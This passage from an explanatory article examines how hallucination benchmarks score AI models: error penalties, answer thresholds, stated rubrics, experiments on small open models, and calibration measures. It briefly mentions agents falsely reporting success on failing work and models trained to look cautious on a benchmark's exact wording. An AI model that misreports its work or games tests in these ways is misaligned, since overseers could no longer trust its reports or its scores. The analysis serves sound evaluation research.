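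| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | September 2026 | 50% | ≈8% | 15% | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | November 2026 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |

The figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones using the benchmark's formulas, and some are off by about a point because of rounding. The last two rows use a revised set of questions.

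Within days of the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. That puts it at about 53% right and 40% wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, led with 33 in the March 2026 results from Artificial Analysis. Accuracy had risen by only about two points, so the two models would have scored almost the same under binary grading. Nearly all of the 20-point gain came from the drop in wrong answers, from about 40% to about 22%.

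Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 in October, with 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median change of 0.6. Fixing bad questions matters more under an error penalty than under binary grading. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly misses the point it should have earned and loses another for the supposed error.

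When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 48. In November, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, the results page showed Gemini 4 Carbon ahead with 54.

Reports conflict on how often Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates, but the number to use is 11%, from the AA-Omniscience v1.1 benchmark's own page. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes its lower figure to the same benchmark. The article probably gives Carbon the figure for Gemini 4 Argon, which the benchmark's page lists at 4%, the lowest of any model. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right, which would fit Argon.

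Argon's hallucination rate was 15% in September, on the earlier questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The new questions, the corrected ones or a change to the model could each explain some of the fall to 4%. Comparing hallucination rates across the two versions of the benchmark is therefore risky, even though the overall scores agree closely.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) mistakenly treats Carbon's 54 as the lowest hallucination score. It also takes "only 54" as a sign that the best models are far from consistently reliable, but most of the missing 46 points come from questions that Carbon didn't answer. Excluding partly correct replies, Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it attempted.

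### How a hallucination rate misleads

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, W/(P + W + D), is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025. If a model with that rate answered half the questions correctly, about 46% of all its responses would be wrong.

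A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines the questions it would get wrong, or because it declines nearly all of them. A model that answered 2 questions in 100 correctly, declined 97 and got one wrong would have a rate of 1/98, or about 1%. MiniCPM5-1B led the ranking with 1% in June 2026. A model with almost any accuracy could have that rate, but one as small as MiniCPM5-1B is unlikely to know many answers to questions written for experts. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate but still gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

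A high hallucination rate can also mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku in 2025 and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026 each answered about 22% of their questions wrong, but Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and Fable's was about 69%. Fable got 68% of its questions right, so the roughly 22% it got wrong made up most of the remaining 32%. If a model learns the answers to questions it used to decline and makes the same number of errors as before, its hallucination rate goes up.

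The Omniscience Index avoids this problem by dividing by all the questions, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it has another weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. Even the most cautious model, however, attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. The leading models now score above 40, so declining everything is a much worse strategy than it was at launch.

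### The moving threshold in the Intelligence Index

On AA-Omniscience, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index gives up to 10 points for accuracy and 5 for non-hallucination, so a model with accuracy a and hallucination rate H earns

10a + 5(1 − H)

points out of a possible 15. The threshold for one more attempt follows from what a right and a wrong answer do to each term.

Of the N questions, N(1 − a) have replies that are not correct. Suppose the model now answers one question that it had declined.

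- If the answer is right, accuracy rises by 1/N, which adds 10/N points. The pool of replies that are not correct also shrinks by one, so the existing errors make up a larger share of it. H rises by about H/(N(1 − a)), which costs 5H/(N(1 − a)) points.
- If the answer is wrong, accuracy stays the same and H rises by 1/(N(1 − a)), which costs 5/(N(1 − a)) points.

With probability p of being right, the attempt pays on average when

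p × [10 − 5H/(1 − a)] > (1 − p) × 5/(1 − a).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − a)/5 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > 1/(2(1 − a) + 1 − H).

| Case | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Stronger model | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| The 100-question example | 40% | 33% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | ≈59% | 11% | 0.58 |
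| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | ≈69% | 1.05 |

The threshold rises with accuracy because each error is a larger share of the replies that are not correct. An error lowers the score two and a half times as much at 68% accuracy as at 20%. The threshold also rises with the hallucination rate, because an abstention lowers the share of errors among those replies, and it does so by more when the model makes more errors.

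Fable's threshold of 1.05, at the end of the table, means that abstaining scores better than giving any answer, even one that is certain to be right. If a model with 2,040 right answers, 660 wrong ones and 300 abstentions, close to Fable's figures, turned one abstention into a right answer, it would gain 0.0033 points for accuracy and lose 0.0036 on the hallucination rate. The net loss is far too small to affect a ranking, and correcting a wrong answer still raises the score, but a measure of reliability shouldn't fall when a model gives one more right answer and no more wrong ones. Rounding in the published figures puts Fable's threshold anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.1.

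Dividing errors by all questions would remove the problem. With the same weights, a right answer would always add 10/N points and a wrong one would always subtract 5/N, so the threshold would be one third for every model. That is lower than any threshold in the table, so Artificial Analysis would have to raise the weight on errors to keep the rule as strict as it is now. Equal weights would raise the threshold to one half. By late November the index had reached version 5.0.1, with the same nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The formula still applies if the weights haven't changed.

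### Whether to penalise errors, and how much

One objection to penalties is that no single value suits every use. Jackson and colleagues set theirs at 1, equal to the reward for a right answer. This is a natural convention, but it isn't based on how much harm an error does. The choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on the Omniscience Index and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42. Astra gave 13 more right answers per 100 questions but about 11 more wrong ones, so Argon would lead if the penalty were above about 1.1. Astra also leads by about six points on F-score, but Argon would lead by half a point under version 5.0's weights.

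This objection applies to any single penalty, including the penalty of zero that binary grading uses. Few people who ask a factual question consider a false answer no worse than an admission of ignorance, so a small penalty is closer than zero to what most users want, even if nobody can defend an exact figure.

The exact penalty often doesn't matter much. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions right per 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong, so Carbon scores higher at any penalty above roughly 0.54, which corresponds to an answer threshold of 0.35. Someone who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong can prefer Carbon without choosing a precise penalty. Publishing the shares of right and wrong answers, along with the penalty at which two models score the same, would let readers make this comparison. These figures would still describe only how the models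 behaved under one prompt, since a model might answer more or fewer questions if the prompt stated the penalty.

Another approach is to average over all possible penalties, as Artificial Analysis does in its Decision Index, a separate ranking for models that choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. For every threshold from 0 to 1, the score assumes that the user accepts an answer if the model's probability is above the threshold and sends the question elsewhere if it isn't. The item's score is the average payoff across all thresholds. A right answer given at 80% scores 98 out of 100, and a wrong one at 80% scores 18. The method avoids choosing one threshold but weights them all equally, which is also a judgment about use. For a hospital that would act only on answers above 95%, the score mostly reflects thresholds it would never apply. The method also needs a probability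 for each answer, which an ordinary written reply doesn't include.

A narrower objection concerns tasks where a failed attempt does little harm. Artificial Analysis gave the example of writing new software features when it launched AA-Omniscience. Suppose a working patch saves a programmer two hours and a broken one wastes five minutes of testing. The general formula then gives an error penalty of 5/120, or about 0.04. An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 4%, so binary grading is close to right for such a task.

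The calculation assumes that the programmer finds the fault in five minutes. If the tests miss it and the patch reaches customers, the harm could outweigh the two hours saved many times over, and the penalty should be well above 1. The right penalty depends on whether someone will catch the error easily, which varies as much within coding as between coding and factual questions. To keep the incentive to try, a benchmark could leave honest failures unpenalised and subtract points only when an agent reports success on work that fails the tests, because false reports of success do the damage.

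The strongest objection to penalised scores is that accuracy measures capability, whereas a penalised score also depends on how willing the test-taker is to answer, as it does in human examinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro even though the two models got nearly the same share of questions right, so the lead doesn't reflect a large gain in knowledge. A researcher studying how knowledge grows with model size would learn more from the two accuracy figures. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the hallucination rate alongside the Omniscience Index, which largely answers the objection for readers who look beyond the headline metric.

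Accuracy has the same defect, though, when models are free to decline. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of the questions right, 5 percentage points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The lower score may reflect less knowledge, or the model may have declined questions it would have got right. It gave neither a fully correct answer nor a wrong one to about 42% of the questions, compared with about 23% for the older model. The published figures can't separate the two explanations. To measure knowledge alone, an evaluator has to make every model answer every question, but the resulting score doesn't show whether a model would decline questions it can't answer correctly if allowed to.

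## Telling the model the scoring rule

The AA-Omniscience prompt encourages models to decline when unsure, but it doesn't state the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which would state the penalty in the question. When they tried this with four frontier models, the models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, though still too rarely. Small open models have mostly reacted to the wording of the rule and hardly at all to the size of the penalty.

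### Adding a rule to existing questions

An open rubric adds the scoring rule to the prompt and keeps the original question and answer key. Kalai and colleagues call a question without this added text a closed rubric. For a threshold of 75%, the evaluator tells the model that abstaining will count as 75% correct and that it should abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%. For binary grading, the evaluator tells the model never to abstain and to guess if unsure. The evaluator can then ask the same question under several rules and check whether the model abstains more often when wrong answers are penalized more heavily.

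A benchmark can also penalize errors without telling the model. But how confident a model should be before answering depends on the penalty, so a model that isn't given the penalty can't work out whether a 60% chance of being right is enough. A hidden penalty therefore partly rewards models whose usual level of caution happens to suit it. Stating the penalty removes that element of luck and lets designers test a range of penalties instead of settling on one for every use.

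Kalai and colleagues would rather change existing benchmarks than write new hallucination tests, which rarely reach the main leaderboards. In OpenAI's blog post, they argue that adding a few such tests isn't enough while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. Suppose a leaderboard averages nine accuracy scores and one hallucination score, and a technique that makes a model more cautious lowers each accuracy score by 7 points. The hallucination score would have to rise by more than 63 points to lift the average.

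Changing the prompt of an established benchmark also makes new results not comparable with old ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of SimpleQA's questions right under the ordinary prompt and 46% when the prompt instructed it to guess.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They wanted to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. In the technique they chose, a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first one; otherwise it replies "I don't know".

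The table gives the average score per question, with and without this two-answer check.

| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
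| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the question stated no rule, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the check also reduced the share of wrong answers (accuracy minus the net score), from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. Across the four models, it removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer it lost.

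With a stated rule, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). But it also raised all four net scores when the penalty was hidden, so a benchmark can encourage this technique without stating its rule. Stating the rule makes the difference at L = 0, where Kalai and colleagues changed the technique. A model told never to abstain gains nothing by saying "I don't know", so they had it choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains at L = 0 come from having two answers to choose from, not from abstaining. None of the scores accounts for the check's three model calls per question.

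Stating the rule also helped without the check. At L = 1, it raised the net score by 3 points per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro, 7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok 4. Abstention rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, however, the check alone raised the net score more than the stated rule alone.

None of the four models was cautious enough for the higher penalties. Without the check, a program that always abstained would have beaten all of them. Their scores ran from −0.05 to −0.31 at L = 3 and from −1.01 to −1.50 at L = 9, according to the figures Moon reproduces from the article.

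The scores at L = 9 also set a minimum for the share of each model's answers that were wrong. If C is the share of questions answered correctly and W the share answered wrongly, Claude Opus 4.5's score means that C − 9W = −1.01. Because C and W can't add up to more than 1, W is at most 0.201, which it reaches only if the model answered every question. If the model answered fewer, a larger share of its answers were wrong. At least 20% of its answers were therefore wrong, and the same calculation gives at least 25% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that correctly followed a 90% threshold would get no more than 10% of its answers wrong.

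### Guessing on request

Telling models to guess gives a cleaner comparison of what they know. Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. o4-mini had originally led because it was more willing to guess. It already answered nearly every question, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of them until the instruction cut that to 1.5%.

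GPT-5-mini usually abstained on questions it would mostly have got wrong. When it answered 62 more of every 100 questions, it gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the extra answers, compared with 43% of the answers it usually gave.

Giving Gemini 4 Argon the same instruction on AA-Omniscience could show whether it withheld right answers there. Claude Opus 4.5's 9-point gain suggests that withheld answers can make a large difference. The other three models in the main experiment gained a point or less because they already attempted at least 93% of the questions.

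### What following a threshold requires

An instruction never to abstain is easy to follow, because the model doesn't need to know how likely it is to be right. A 75% threshold is harder to follow. Moon lists three requirements: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. If a model abstains more when a rule mentions abstaining, that shows only that the first requirement is met.

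In November 2026, Moon tested these requirements on four families of fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each family supplied three checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive stages of training. The questions were short factual ones from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The table shows how often the 12 checkpoints abstained, on average, on 500 of these questions.

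| Text added to the question | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule at 75% | 20% |
| The same threshold expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule at 75% | 35% and 10% |
| The rule at 75% and a request for a short reply | 9% |
| An instruction to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know, with no threshold | 55% |
| "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", with no threshold | 54% |
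| The same line with the rule at 75% | 91% |

All the rules in the table that state a threshold set it at 75%, so a model that followed them would abstain equally often under each. But adding one line that named "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%.

The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already 93% at the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise. Without the line it had plenty of room, but it fell by 5.5 points.

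Moon also checked whether each checkpoint's decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model that follows the rule and declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 75% and 90%, because it has estimated its chance of being right at 50% or less. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of items on average, and the released version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40.1%. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, and changing the threshold in the prompt might shift the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A model that always abstains would pass the check, so passing doesn't prove that a model follows the rule.

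With the "I abstain" line, reversals were far less common, occurring on only 2% of items on average. A model would behave this way if it gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct. It would be following the rule, but its estimates would be too low. When told to guess, the released OLMo 3 correctly answered 32% of the 483 questions (out of 500) that it had declined at a threshold of 50%.

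Moon removed the need for self-assessment by telling each checkpoint the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt also included the answer and the scoring rule, and the checkpoint had to choose whether to answer or abstain. At a stated 70%, for example, a model should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that changed its behavior gradually around the threshold would also score below 1, but one such model would typically score 0.22. When Moon left out the question and answer and posed the same choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18.

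This suggests a problem with applying the threshold, at least for OLMo 3, whose responses depended heavily on the stated probability. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own assessment of the answer had about as much influence as the number in the prompt, so their results are harder to interpret. The evidence on whether the checkpoints declined the right questions is even weaker, because the result depended on the grader and on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts.

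### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can't apply a threshold, a separate program can do it. Moon had each checkpoint guess an answer, then asked it in a new conversation whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". Those probabilities were far too high, so Moon used questions with known answers to convert each one into the rate at which answers with similar probabilities had been right. The program gave the answer only if the converted value was above the threshold.

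| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Share of those right | Answered by the outside program | Share of those right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The program is designed so that it can't answer more questions as the threshold rises. At 50%, with the matching error penalty of 1, it beat the "I abstain" line by 0.13 points per question, and did so for all 12 checkpoints. Most of that gain probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear difference in how well the two methods chose which questions to answer when they answered the same number. At 75%, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Even at 50%, the program achieved only 39% of the gain possible from choosing perfectly which answers to give.

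These results depend on having known answers from the same set of questions. When Moon did the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at a 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining. It also trailed the "I abstain" line by about 0.28 points per question at L = 3. With the conversion done on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at 50%. A converted value of 80% evidently meant different things on the two sets. The method therefore needs quite a few questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask. For OLMo 3 at 75%, the program scored worse than always abstaining with 100 such questions and better with 200.

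### Training a model to follow thresholds

Moon also tried to teach the released OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared with the threshold set at 50% and at 90%, and the training target was an answer only when the converted probability was above the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 50% and none at 90%. At 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, though it should have answered more than at 50%. At 75%, also new to it, it answered 1% and did no better than a program that always abstained.

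A version trained on four thresholds responded more sensibly to them, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Its decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on only 0.1% of items. It also beat constant abstention at 40% and 60%, two thresholds it wasn't trained on. It failed a test Moon had fixed in advance, which compared its decisions with the outside program's, but that test measures whether it learned its training rule exactly, which compliance doesn't require. The comparison rests on one training run, and this version was trained on 50% more examples than the first.

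The first method worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the unseen 75% threshold rose from −0.054 to 0.088 after training, again in a single run. Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence, so that a program could apply the threshold, largely failed. In two of three runs, the model learned to state 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Moon concludes that these trials don't rule out training a model to follow thresholds. Other groups have had mixed results with reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards.

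### Other tests of stated stakes

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored better on multiple-choice questions when the prompt stated the points for right, wrong and refused answers. The effect was small. On GPQA, with a penalty of 8 for each error, stating the points raised the average score from −3.66 to −3.47. With low penalties, it slightly lowered the average, because models refused some questions on which even a blind guess would have had a higher expected score than refusing.

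In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu and colleagues kept the scoring but replaced the questions with a pure gamble among four options, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could weigh gains and losses, but they rarely did so while also answering a question. This fits the higher score in the abstract version of Moon's test.

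Using separate prompts for the answer, the model's confidence and the decision whether to answer or refuse raised the average GPQA score at a penalty of 8 to −1.31. That is still worse than refusing everything, and splitting the prompts lowered scores when penalties were low. Putting all three steps in one prompt did not consistently help.

Later models did no better with much larger penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini with penalties of up to 100, which implies a confidence threshold of 99%. The models barely changed how often they abstained. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer also had almost no effect.

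Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score across penalties of 10 or more for all ten models in their main results. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every average stayed below zero, so abstaining on every question would still have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was usually much too high, and an outside threshold can't fix that without a correction like Moon's.

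Moon's survey of earlier research describes two further studies from 2026. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not by the right amount. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should have answered almost any question it could reasonably guess at. Together with the refusals that Wu and colleagues saw at low penalties, this suggests that some models adjust too little to the stakes, abstaining too often when the stakes are low and guessing too often when they are high.

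The other study, I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues, found that models reacted far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A model that followed the rule would respond the same way to either if they implied the same threshold. Moon's checkpoints hardly responded to the size of the reward for abstaining, which equals the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Moon interprets the two results to mean that whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than how large the reward is.

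### Large and small models compared

Moon ran the released version of each small model on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, using Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. The questions and grader differ from those Kalai and colleagues used, so only large differences between the two groups are meaningful.

| Model | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
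| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.36 | −1.17 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −1.95 | −6.17 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −2.27 | −6.65 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −2.47 | −7.33 |

Every model in the table would have scored higher by always abstaining. OLMo 3's score at L = 9 is close to Grok 4's, but for different reasons. Grok 4 can correctly answer about half of SimpleQA's questions, but it attempted too many of the rest. OLMo 3 abstained on 86% of the questions at that threshold, and it answered only 6% correctly under the ordinary prompt. At L = 3 it answered 24 questions, all incorrectly.

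The groups differed most clearly in how they responded to a higher threshold. Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models usually abstained more as the threshold rose, while none of the four small models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. The rule's wording alone doesn't easily explain the frontier models' increase, because only the number changed. But Kalai and colleagues didn't report whether individual decisions were consistent across thresholds, so their results show that these models respond to the threshold and not that they apply it correctly.

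Size doesn't fully explain the difference. Two open models with 32 billion parameters abstained about equally often at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, still scored 0.33 at L = 3, so a model can do well under a stated rule without responding to its threshold. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining almost entirely when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, but it hardly reacted to the penalties that Wang and colleagues set. Wang and colleagues also used much harder questions, which may explain part of the contrast.

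All the frontier results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models are probably better at abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon's AA-Omniscience results from November 2026 would give it about 17 points per 100 questions at L = 9, well above the zero it would get by always abstaining. That prompt stated no threshold, so the result shows restraint on one benchmark but doesn't show whether the model can adjust to different stakes.

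### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could score well under every stated rule and still present a guess as fact when a user asks a question without stating a rule.

Their proposal would nonetheless weaken one reason for bluffing. If every benchmark stated its rule, a model could guess on tests that rewarded guessing, and a developer who made it more cautious with ordinary users would lose no points. Open rubrics alone wouldn't reward that caution, though, because none of the scores would depend on how the model behaves when the prompt states no rule. Measuring that behaviour requires a closed-rubric test that penalises errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such a test could also vary the penalty by subject to measure whether a model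 recognises which mistakes are serious, although they note that the harm of different errors is hard to judge.

The company that builds a product can also set the threshold. A company that builds a medical assistant can put one in the standing instructions that accompany every question, and a company that builds a brainstorming tool can choose a lower one. Both would rely on the model to follow the stated threshold, which is the ability open rubrics test. Moon's results suggest that companies using a small open model would do better to apply the threshold in their own software, if they have suitable questions with known answers.

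Good behavior under a benchmark's wording may not carry over to other wordings. After Moon's threshold training, OLMo 3 answered 1% of questions at a stated threshold of 75%. With "Keep your reply to a few words" in front of the question, it answered 93% to 94%, and the version trained on four thresholds answered 93%. A developer who trained a model on the exact text of an open rubric could earn a high score for caution even if the model stopped being cautious when a user asked for a short answer. Evaluators could guard against this by varying the rule's wording and keeping some versions private.

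## Scoring the confidence a model states

An evaluator can ask for an answer and the probability that it is correct, and score both, instead of stating a threshold in the question. People who use the answer can then apply whatever threshold suits them. Choosing the score is hard because the best-known measure of stated confidence gives a perfect result to a model that gets every answer wrong and states zero confidence in each.

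### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

That measure is the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led the work on the exam, which *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes. They prompt the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, in that order. A language-model judge marks the answer and copies out the confidence. The scoring code then groups answers with similar confidence and, for each group, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the root mean square of those gaps.

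Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and half of each group are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 40 and 10 points, so the calibration error is √((1,600 + 100)/2), or about 29 points. This is higher than the plain average of 25 because squaring gives the larger gap more weight.

The table combines that paper's results for three older models with later ones from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard as of November 2026. The error is a root mean square, which is never smaller than the plain average, so a model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus the error.

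| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

Higher accuracy alone could explain much of the apparent improvement in calibration since GPT-4o. A model that claimed 92% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 89% if it got 3% of the questions right, and 37% if it got 55% right. The leaderboard's top entry in November had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39%, which is consistent with a model that rarely expresses doubt. The runner-up had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46.5%, but an error of only 20%, so its average confidence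 was at most 67%. Scale Labs calls calibration error an important metric but ranks models by accuracy, so the runner-up's lower error did not improve its rank. Sonnet 5.5, marked as new, had no calibration figure.

The way the exam's questions were chosen also inflates the calibration error, at least for older models. Contributors tested each question on a set of frontier models, including GPT-4o and o1, and submitted it only if all the models failed, or all but one on multiple-choice questions. If one of those models were perfectly calibrated and gave 80% confidence to its answers on 1,000 candidate questions, the filter would discard the 800 it got right and could keep only the 200 it got wrong. On the finished exam, the model would give 80% confidence to answers that were almost all wrong. Newer models were not used in the filtering, so their errors are better evidence of overconfidence,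 although they may share some of the older models' misconceptions. Disputed answers also add a little to the calibration error. Audits put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public questions. If every dispute meant a faulty answer key, a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would still have a calibration error of about 15%.

Easy questions can produce the opposite result. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) also tested models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. o3 got 96.7% right but averaged only 84% confidence, for a calibration error of 24%. In the same Scale AI results, o3-mini averaged 100% confidence, got 96.2% right and had an error of 4%. A model that always claims certainty has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so it appears well calibrated only when the test is easy.

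### Two counterexamples, and a third

Scale Labs interprets high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not properly measure hallucination, and give two extreme cases. A model that answers every question wrongly at 0% confidence hallucinates every time but has a calibration error of zero. One that answers every question correctly at 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the maximum error, 100%.

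A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 30 right. The first gives every answer 30% confidence, so its calibration error is zero. The second gives its right answers 90% and its wrong ones 10%, so its calibration error is 10%. Users would much prefer the second model's confidence levels because they separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but the first model scores better on calibration error.

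Abstaining can also count against a model. The exam's judge records 100% confidence whenever a reply states none, so a bare "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. A wild guess with a stated confidence of 0% would not count against the model.

These flaws matter more when an evaluator uses the figure to rank models. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index averages six tests, including one of miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, and a lower score means a safer model, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A developer could improve the miscalibration score by having a model state lower confidence in the same wrong answers. That would help users who read the confidence, but the model would invent as many answers as before.

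### The Brier score and proper scoring

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to score weather forecasts such as "a 70% chance of rain". For one answer with stated probability p, the score is (p − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An evaluator averages this over all answers, and lower is better. In the example above, the model that always states 30% has a Brier score of 0.21, and the one that separates its answers has 0.01.

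A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. To check this for the Brier score, suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The model's choice of p affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. Any p above or below q makes the expected score worse.

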